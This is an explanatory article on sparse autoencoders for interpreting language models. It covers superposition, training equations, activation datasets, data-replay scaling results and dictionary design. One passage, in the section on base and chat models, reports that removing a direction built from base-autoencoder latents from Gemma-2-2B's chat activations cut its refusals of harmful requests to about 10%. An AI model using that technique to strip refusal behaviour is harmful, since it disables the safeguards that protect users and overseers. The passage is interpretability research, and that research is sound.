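# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting neural networks: what each part does and how the method scales

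## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why train one on a network's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of another, larger network in a form that people may be able to read. The larger network, usually a language model, is called the subject model. The autoencoder takes in a vector that the subject model has computed and approximates it by combining a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as legal language or Hebrew text. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

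### What there is to read

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Such a vector, at one place and for one token, is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a natural place to look is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that depends on the token alone, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output:

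new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Inside an MLP, each coordinate of an activation is a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not, so the obvious approach of reading an activation one coordinate at a time is often difficult. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are common enough that researchers have looked for other units to interpret, though some recent work finds neurons easier to interpret than commonly thought.

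There is even less reason to expect the residual stream's coordinates to be readable. If you rotated the whole stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave identically with different coordinates. An MLP's hidden layer does not allow this, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In practice, the stream's coordinates are less arbitrary than this argument implies. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Their finding is no reason to think that each coordinate has a single meaning.

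### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

If coordinates are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. On the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends that way. A concept represented like this is a feature. An activation x is then roughly a constant plus a weighted sum,

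x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on this token. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

Researchers disagree about how much of a network represents features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version has a good deal of support and is very hard to refute. Results can also depend on which concept researchers test. Linear probes (classifiers that read off a single direction) trained on a model of the board game Othello distinguished black discs from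 white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues criticize much of the literature, including work on sparse autoencoders, for adopting the hypothesis as a working assumption without testing it.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active, because they seldom overlap with other active features.

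*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a very small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper says it is unclear what carries over to real networks.

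Suppose a layer must store m features, with at most k active at a time, and a linear probe must be able to read each one to within a fixed error. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together.

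Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neither hypothesis is an established fact about large language models. We would expect polysemantic neurons under superposition, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

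If features are directions and they outnumber the dimensions, a researcher has to look for more directions than any set of perpendicular axes can contain. This rules out principal component analysis, the standard way of finding directions in data. The search becomes feasible when there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) takes this as the setting for its theory.

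### The equations

A sparse autoencoder turns this into something one can train. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows, and each row produces a score for x. The bias b_enc shifts those scores up or down, and the nonlinearity σ sets many of them to zero. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, f, has m numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. A latent is active when its number is above zero. The m columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the directions the autoencoder has learned, one for each latent. Together they form the dictionary, and m is its width. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's number in f, plus a constant offset b_dec.

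Many papers subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This changes only the value of b_enc that does the same job.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, S(f) measures how far f is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A common choice for S is the L1 norm, which for non-negative numbers is their sum. Some designs drop the second term and instead use a σ that keeps only a fixed number of the largest scores. The autoencoder needs some way of enforcing sparsity, because a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions can copy its input perfectly without separating anything.

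The setup has five parts. The activation dataset, a large collection of vectors recorded from the subject model, determines what the autoencoder can learn about. The overcomplete dictionary has more latents (m) than the activations have dimensions (d), so it can represent more features than dimensions. The reconstruction objective trains the latents to capture what is in the activations. The sparsity constraint selects one explanation of each activation from the many that would reconstruct it equally well. Diagnostics of feature quality test whether the latents mean anything, which the loss does not measure.

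Most of these ideas predate language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* described patches of natural images as sums of learned basis functions, found by minimising squared error plus a sparseness term. The learned functions were small oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method solved a separate optimisation problem for every image, which an autoencoder replaces with a single pass through an encoder. Bricken and colleagues, who ran some of the first sparse autoencoder experiments on language models, chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that stronger solvers might recover directions that the language model itself cannot access.

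### An example by hand

Take a subject model with two-dimensional activations, and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6). This equals 2·d₃, but it also equals 1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂, whose weights are the coordinates of x. More generally, x = (1.2 − 0.6c)·d₁ + (1.6 − 0.8c)·d₂ + c·d₃ for any c from 0 to 2. These infinitely many combinations all have zero reconstruction error, so the first term of the loss is the same for all of them.

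Sparsity can distinguish between these answers. The answer 2·d₃ uses one latent, the coordinate answer uses two, and everything in between uses three. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights here, is also lowest for 2·d₃. It equals 2.8 − 0.4c, where c is the weight on d₃, so it falls from 2.8 for the coordinate answer to 2.0 for d₃ alone.

The encoder has to arrive at that choice in one step. Let its rows equal the decoder directions, as in the design that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, and set the biases to zero. The three scores are then the dot products of x with the three directions: 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All are positive, so a ReLU removes none of them, and the reconstruction is

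1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂ + 2.0·d₃ = (2.4, 3.2)

This sum is twice the right answer because the directions overlap, so the same content is counted twice. Keeping only the largest score and setting the others to zero gives the exact answer, 2·d₃ = (1.2, 1.6).

Another way to turn off the first latent for x is to replace its encoder row (1, 0) with (1, −0.75). The new row still gives d₁ a score of 1 but gives d₃ a score of 0, so the latent stays off. Garg and colleagues show that linear readout generally requires the vector that reads a feature to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, though those directions may overlap with one another. This is a reason to let encoder rows differ from decoder directions.

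The sparse answer can be wrong, because sparsity makes the answer unique by assuming that certain cases do not occur. The subject model may have two separate features along d₁ and d₂, both present, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Then 2·d₃ is sparse and reproduces the activation exactly, but it identifies the wrong feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a parallel with colours. They put red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane, where a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. If a colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, the point can only be the dark red, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon, which contains all three.

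### Latents and features

The terms "feature" and "latent" need to be kept separate because the autoencoder may not recover the subject model's features. A feature is a concept that the subject model is supposed to represent as a direction. A latent is one learned unit of the autoencoder, consisting of an encoder row, a number in f and a decoder direction. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and add that a latent *may* encode a feature. The third latent in the example is part of the dictionary, but it may not correspond to a feature in the subject model.

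Papers often use "feature" more loosely than this. Bricken and colleagues also use it for the learned units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word, for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits, with dictionary elements now the dominant one. A claim that an autoencoder "found a million features" usually means a million latents.

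A feature is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their work on toy models. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network may rely on something nobody has a word for. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement, that changing the feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

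Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so any evidence that a latent matches one of them is indirect. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations from known directions.

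## Which activations should it be trained on, and how many are needed?

Researchers build the activation dataset for a real subject model by running the model on text, which involves several choices. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the process in unusual detail in *Gemma Scope*. They trained more than 400 autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 language models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each.

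### Text, layer and site

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on activations from text similar to the subject model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the training data of Gemma 1, the generation before their subject model. Of the kinds of text they tested, their autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the autoencoders did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English.

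Gemma Scope trained separate autoencoders at three sites in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The residual stream is a running total, so it suits studying what the model represents at a given depth, while the other two sites show what a single layer adds.

Reconstruction errors also harm the subject model's predictions more at some sites than at others. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. It rose most for the residual stream, although the autoencoders captured roughly the same share of the variance at all three sites. This is probably because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it.

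This ordering does not always hold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders trained on attention outputs did worst in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. They recorded the attention output after its final linear map, whereas Lieberum and colleagues recorded it before, so the two results are not directly comparable. The residual-stream and MLP autoencoders worked well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that.

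### Preparing the vectors

The subject model's weights stay fixed while it processes the text, and every token yields one vector per site. In Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error was close to zero at the very start of a passage and rose quickly over the first few tokens, so a dataset of short excerpts would contain an unusually large share of tokens that are easy to reconstruct.

Some tokens are best left out of training. Language models often mark the start of a text with a special token, whose activation vector can be far longer than the others. If a vector is ten times as long as the rest and the autoencoder reconstructs it with the same relative error, it adds a hundred times as much to the squared error. Training would then focus heavily on reconstructing a token that is the same in every document. Lieberum and colleagues dropped the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, along with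 padding. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also discarded any activation more than ten times the reference length.

The remaining activations are then scaled, because raw activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If those at one site are ten times as long as those at another, the squared error is a hundred times as large, but a penalty on the number of active latents stays the same, so the same λ would enforce much less sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations at a site by one fixed number, chosen to make their mean squared length 1, which let them reuse settings across sites. After training, they adjusted the autoencoder's parameters so that it accepts unscaled activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, instead scaled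 activations to unit length. If each vector is scaled separately, this removes any information that its length carried.

The last step is to shuffle the activations, because neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic, a language and a style. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations from 1,024-token passages would cover only four passages, and the training update would fit those four. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. They guessed, without testing it, that a perfect shuffle would not help much more.

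### Storing activations or making them afresh

Each training step is quick because an autoencoder is so shallow, so supplying the data can become the bottleneck. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB at 32-bit precision, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations in all. Training a single autoencoder at full speed on the 9B model required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, so they had several training jobs share each stream of data.

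The alternative is to stream activations, generating them, using them once and discarding them. Streaming needs little disk space, but the subject model has to run again for every new autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage therefore suits researchers who expect to try many widths and sparsity levels on the same data. Streaming makes more sense when disk space is short or all the settings are known in advance.

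A compromise is to store a smaller set of activations and train on it many times. Whether this works depends on how much the autoencoder learns from repeated activations compared with new ones.

### How many distinct activations are enough?

Replay gives the autoencoder more chances to fit the features that are in the buffer, but cannot add one that is missing. Suppose a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and the buffer holds U activations. If the samples are independent, the probability that the feature is absent is

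(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a buffer of 20 million activations contains two examples on average, but about 13.5% of such buffers contain none. With a buffer of 1 million, the figure is about 90%. These figures assume that tokens are independent, but real tokens are not, and clustering makes a miss more likely. If the feature occurred at the same overall rate but always in runs of ten tokens, about 82% of the 20-million buffers would contain no examples.

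Koriagin and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying the number of distinct activations separately from the total number of presentations, N, which includes repeats. They recorded the residual stream at layer 15 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B on web text. They did 96 training runs, one for each combination of three values of N (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion), four dictionary widths and eight buffer sizes from N/128 to N. Every autoencoder used an average of 32 latents per token. They mainly measured explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, on a million tokens kept out of training.

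Small buffers of activations did badly, however many times the autoencoder went through them. With 128 million presentations and about 16,000 latents, explained variance was 0.580 for a buffer of 1 million activations and 0.639 when every activation was new. Widening the dictionary barely helped at that buffer size, with explained variance reaching only 0.587 at twice the width and 0.586 at four times.

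Larger buffers soon stopped helping, though. Koriagin and colleagues counted a buffer as large enough if its explained variance was within 0.005 of the best on the same curve. With 1.28 billion presentations, the smallest buffers that qualified were:

| Width | Best explained variance | Buffer needed | Passes over the buffer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 152.6 GiB |
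| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Each activation from Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, which take 8 KiB at two bytes each. Storing 1.28 billion distinct activations therefore takes 9.54 TiB, while storing 20 million takes 152.6 GiB, 64 times less. Across the whole grid, storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64.

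At this budget, doubling the width doubled the buffer needed. Once the budget was adequate, training for longer barely changed the required size. The three narrower dictionaries needed the same buffers at 640 million presentations as at 1.28 billion, so the saving grows with the length of training. The saving also depends on the tolerance. At 640 million presentations, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the buffer for three of the four widths, and the saving for the widest dictionary was then only a factor of four.

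### A formula for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues summarised the grid with a formula adapted from work on training language models with limited text. An activation's first presentation counts in full, and each later one counts for less. If R = N/U − 1 is the number of repeats, and the r-th repeat is worth e^(−r/R\*) of a fresh activation, adding up the repeats gives an effective number of activations:

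N_eff = U · [1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

The constant R\* sets how quickly replay loses its value. When R is much smaller than R\*, N_eff is close to N and replay is almost as good as new data. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R\*). Explained variance (EV) then depends on the width D and the effective count:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N_eff^(−0.477)

R\* = 103.3 · D^(−0.526)

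The second term of the first equation is the error due to a limited dictionary, and the third is the error due to limited data. The units are inferred, because the printed constants match the paper's measurements only if D is counted in thousands of latents and activations are counted in millions.

With those units, R\* is about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest, so the benefit of replay fades sooner in wide dictionaries. For the 16k dictionary with a buffer of 20 million and 1.28 billion presentations, the effective count is about 466 million. The formula then predicts an explained variance of 0.651, and the best measured value on that curve is 0.653. For the buffer of 1 million with 128 million presentations, it predicts 0.580, which is also the measured value.

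The formula is less reliable for choosing a buffer than these two cases suggest. Its typical error over the grid is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance that defines "large enough". For six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, it gave a buffer one grid step too large, which wastes disk space but doesn't harm the autoencoder. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted the formula to only the smallest and largest budgets, its error at the middle budget was 0.0031. When they left the widest dictionary out of the fit, the formula predicted that dictionary's results well at the largest budget but less well at the smaller ones, where training was too short.

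The levelling-off appeared in every setting tested. It held at layers 5 and 25 of the same model, in three sizes of Qwen3, and for three ways of enforcing sparsity, all of which needed 40 million activations. The 32k dictionary again needed 40 million on Python code, but 80 million on mathematical text. These checks used a single width, so they give little evidence that the fitted constants hold in other settings. The main grid also had only one run per setting, so we do not know how much of a 0.005 difference could be due to chance.

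Koriagin and colleagues also ran standard tests of the latents on 24 of the autoencoders, and none showed a sharp drop at the recommended buffer size. Results on sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents can classify a known concept, hardly changed with buffer size. Feature absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, got somewhat worse with more distinct data in the two wider dictionaries tested.

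These results support replay when reconstruction is the main goal. They are weaker evidence about rare features, because explained variance is an average over tokens and a feature that appears once in 10 million tokens barely affects it. A buffer could be large enough by this measure and still contain no examples of many such features.

### Does less data lead to the same latents?

Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. They tested four autoencoder designs on three subject models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B). They used a streaming setup in which they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations each time new ones arrived and used those once.

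Autoencoders trained on the small datasets did well by most functional measures. The subject model's predictions were close to those with the 500-million reference, with only a modest gap at 5 million, and sparse probing scores were broadly similar. Other scores varied without a clear trend. However, some of the good reconstruction was easy to achieve because the autoencoders were not always very sparse. One of the ReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had about 1,300 latents active per token even with the full data.

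They then asked whether the small-data autoencoders had learned the same latents as the reference. An algorithm paired every latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so as to maximise total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

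| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so that tokens use a fixed number of latents on average. When it was trained on 5 million activations, most of its latents had a recognisable partner in the reference, but very few pointed in nearly the same direction as their partner. Having a partner is weak evidence that two latents respond to the same thing. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the latent trained on less data responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

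So good functional scores do not guarantee that training will find the same latents again. The paper proves that the two dictionaries converge as data grows, but only by assuming that training finds the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. The second is a strong assumption, because different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well.

It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data. Even with identical data, different random seeds produce different latents, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target. Ghosh and colleagues also say that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each selected activation once, which is hard to reconcile with their batch size of 2,048. At that size, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the small runs were that short,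 some of the disagreement may reflect too little training. Koriagin and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the number of presentations fixed, but they did not check whether replay recovers the same latents.

The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues selected each new activation to be as far as possible from those already chosen. This favoured long vectors and raised the average length by 29% in the 5-million set for Gemma-2-2B. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than those trained on a random selection, but a language model's descriptions of their latents predicted the latents' activity better in 79% of comparisons. A random sample is the safer default if the aim is to represent what the subject model usually does.

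### Base models and chat models

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of general text, which gives a base model, and then finetune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. An autoencoder trained on the base model may not suit the chat model that people use, because both the text and the subject model's weights have changed.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. They trained autoencoders on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and tested them on six pairs of base and chat models at three depths. Switching to chat transcripts while keeping the base model raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. Autoencoders trained directly on the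 chat models were about 9% better than the transferred ones, although they were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens. The Qwen models were an exception, with little loss at any stage, perhaps because their base training already included many conversations.

Galichin and colleagues found that the similarity between base and finetuned activations only partly explains why autoencoders transfer successfully. On identical text, 13% to 17% of tokens had clearly different activations in the two models (cosine similarity below 0.9), yet the base autoencoders still reconstructed them reasonably well. Different latents were active, which suggests that finetuning often changes when existing features are used rather than creating new ones.

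They tested this on refusals, where the chat version of Gemma-2-2B declines harmful requests and the base version does not. They took the 64 latents from the base autoencoder whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined their directions. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses from nearly all to about 10%. The base autoencoder's latents were therefore enough to control refusal, although the combined direction only partly matched the one that best separates harmful from harmless requests (cosine similarity 0.51).

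Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's prediction loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat version itself. The gap in explained variance was larger. They speculate that the base autoencoders miss chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. A researcher studying a chatbot may be looking for those features.

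In the successor project, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) finetuned the base autoencoders on conversations. The user prompts came from public datasets, and the Gemma 3 chat models generated the responses. Finetuning exposes the autoencoders to the kind of text the chat models produce without training them from scratch, and keeps them directly comparable with the base versions.

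### One data point per turn

The training described so far treats each token as one data point, which becomes unwieldy in long conversations. An autoencoder with 128 active latents per token produces 128,000 activations for a 1,000-token response, and many of them concern particular words or syntax. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) instead average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train the autoencoder on the average. The autoencoder's design stays the same, and the whole response gets about 128 active latents.

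Averaging activations over each turn suppresses what varies from token to token and keeps what persists, such as topic or style. It also shrinks the dataset. One collection of chat transcripts gave 266 million single-token activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only about 1.58 million turn averages.

The two kinds of data are different enough that autoencoders do not transfer well between them. The errors below are relative to the activations' mean squared length, so an autoencoder that always output zero would score 1:

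| Trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both (nested) | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested version is a single autoencoder. Half of its latents must reconstruct the turn average, and the full set reconstructs each token. It performs almost as well as the specialised autoencoders on both tasks.

In one example, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The single-token latents related to digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to this kind of number puzzle.

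Der and colleagues had a language model judge the two approaches on 2,000 turns. Given descriptions of the active latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 95.0% of the time with single-token latents and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. Asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time. Single-token latents are therefore better for identifying a specific text, and turn-averaged ones for summarising it. However, the preference for turn-averaged lists fell to 50.6%, no better than chance, in a separate check that supplied the start of the judge's answer. A second judge model favoured turn averages either way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents the method as preliminary, and the experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter model.

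Autoencoders trained only on the assistant's turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on the user's turns. Training on both cut the error on user turns by more than half.

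## How does the dictionary work, and why do some of its entries go unused?

A latent's decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction, while its encoder row and bias determine when it is active and how strongly. Cunningham and colleagues tied the row to the column, but most later designs train the two separately, which doubles the number of weights.

### Reading and writing

When features overlap, a latent needs different vectors for its encoder row and decoder column, because the row also has to avoid responding to neighbouring features. Bricken and colleagues saw this in three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The latents' decoder columns were similar, but the angles between their encoder rows were larger, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of string. In Neel Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's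 encoder row and its decoder column was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

Researchers use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer the subject model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

An encoder row and its decoder column can also end up too far apart. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured their dot product for every latent. If the dot product is 1, adding one copy of the column to the activation makes an active latent add exactly one more copy to the reconstruction. In trained autoencoders, the values clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with low values were less likely to reappear in a second autoencoder (a correlation of 0.65) and did slightly worse on automated interpretability (0.32). Even when the dot product is 1, the row can tilt away from the column. In the worked example earlier, the encoder row (1,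 −0.75) did not respond to d₃, yet its dot product with its own column, (1, 0), is 1.

### Scale, starting point and offset

If columns could be any length, training could make the L1 penalty almost vanish by stretching the columns and shrinking the strengths, without making the code any sparser. For example, a latent with strength 2 and a column of length 1 adds the same vector as a latent with strength 0.02 and a column of length 100 in the same direction, but the second latent's L1 penalty is 100 times smaller. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every column at length 1. This also makes a latent's strength equal to the length of the vector it adds, so strengths are comparable across latents.

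Resetting the columns to length 1 after every training step interferes with the Adam optimiser, so training must also remove the part of the gradient that points along each column. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team dropped the constraint and instead multiplied each latent's strength by its column's length inside the penalty. Both versions of the latent above then incur the same penalty. The team considered this the most important change to its training setup, but still rescaled the columns to length 1 after training for analysis. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active don't use this penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the constraint anyway because it slightly improved reconstruction.

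A common way to initialize a sparse autoencoder is to point the decoder columns in random directions and copy them into the encoder rows. The encoder matrix then starts as the decoder's transpose, although the two can diverge from the first training step. To see why this helps, suppose that only one latent is active and that its decoder column is d, of length 1. If its encoder row is also d, the latent adds (d·x)d to the reconstruction, which is exactly the part of x that lies along d, and the squared error falls by (d·x)². If its row is an unrelated random vector w, the latent adds (w·x)d, which points away from x about half the time. The squared error then rises by (w·x)² on average, so training begins by reducing the latent's activation.

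With many latents, the copies can add up to too much, as they did in the worked example. Anthropic's team noticed that wider dictionaries started training with a larger error. By its January 2025 update, the team was scaling down the encoder rows by the ratio of dimensions to latents.

The decoder bias is what the autoencoder outputs when no latent is active. It can hold whatever all the activations have in common, leaving the latents to describe how one token differs from another. Bricken and colleagues initialised it to the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations) and subtracted it from each activation before encoding. Subtracting it can greatly affect how many latents work at the start of training.

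### What a wide dictionary costs

Designers can choose how overcomplete to make a dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 256 times the number of neurons in the layer. A dictionary of 131,072 latents for activations with 4,096 dimensions is 32 times overcomplete. Its encoder and decoder matrices each have 131,072 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million weights, or about 1.07 billion in total. At four bytes each, these weights take up 4 GiB of memory. Training with Adam takes about 16 GiB, because every weight also needs a gradient and two running averages.

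The encoder must score every latent to find which ones are active, which takes 537 million multiplications per token. The decoder only has to add up the columns of the active latents. With 32 active latents, this takes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 multiplications, about four thousand times fewer. A subject model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so encoding the activations of one layer adds about 7%.

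Gao and colleagues exploited the same imbalance during training. Their code skips inactive latents in the decoder and in every gradient, which leaves the encoder's scoring as the only full matrix multiplication. In theory, this reduces training compute by up to a factor of six. The scores then take up much of the memory. Most of their experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, and a dictionary of the width above would produce about 17 billion scores for each one.

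Another way to reduce the resources a dictionary needs is to remove most of its weights. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) gave each decoder column only a few nonzero entries, at positions drawn at random before training, and tied the encoder to the decoder. The random pattern makes it likely that any small set of columns covers many different coordinates, which limits how easily one set of latents can be mistaken for another. For a layer of Qwen2.5-3B with 2,048 dimensions and 16,384 latents, using seven entries per column reduced the decoder's learned values from 33.6 million to 114,688, a factor of 293.

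The scores measure how much of the subject model's predictive ability remained when reconstructions replaced its activations. A score of 0 is equivalent to setting the activations to zero, and 1 to leaving them unchanged. On Qwen, the seven-entry dictionary scored 0.828 and an ordinary one scored 0.983. The gap was much wider on a layer of Llama-3.2-1B, where the scores were 0.608 and 0.958. Two language models also rated the coherence of latents from dictionaries for Pythia-70M on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.8 for a seven-entry dictionary and 3.6 for an ordinary one, but the difference disappeared with 200 entries per column.

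These tests were small. The main training set had 200,000 tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, and no dictionary had more than 16,384 entries. The case for saving parameters is strongest for dictionaries with millions of entries, but Mendoza-Smith did not test the design at that size.

### One pass instead of a search

Once the dictionary is fixed, finding the best code for an activation x means choosing at most k columns, and a weight for each, so that their weighted sum is as close to x as possible. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Approximate methods work in rounds. In each round, orthogonal matching pursuit picks the column that best matches the part of x still unexplained, then refits the weights of all the columns chosen so far.

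An encoder's single pass is much faster than matching pursuit. On one GPU, Mendoza-Smith's encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second, compared with about 13,000 for matching pursuit. But matching pursuit's reconstruction error was 15 to 25% lower than the encoder's on the same Pythia-70M dictionaries.

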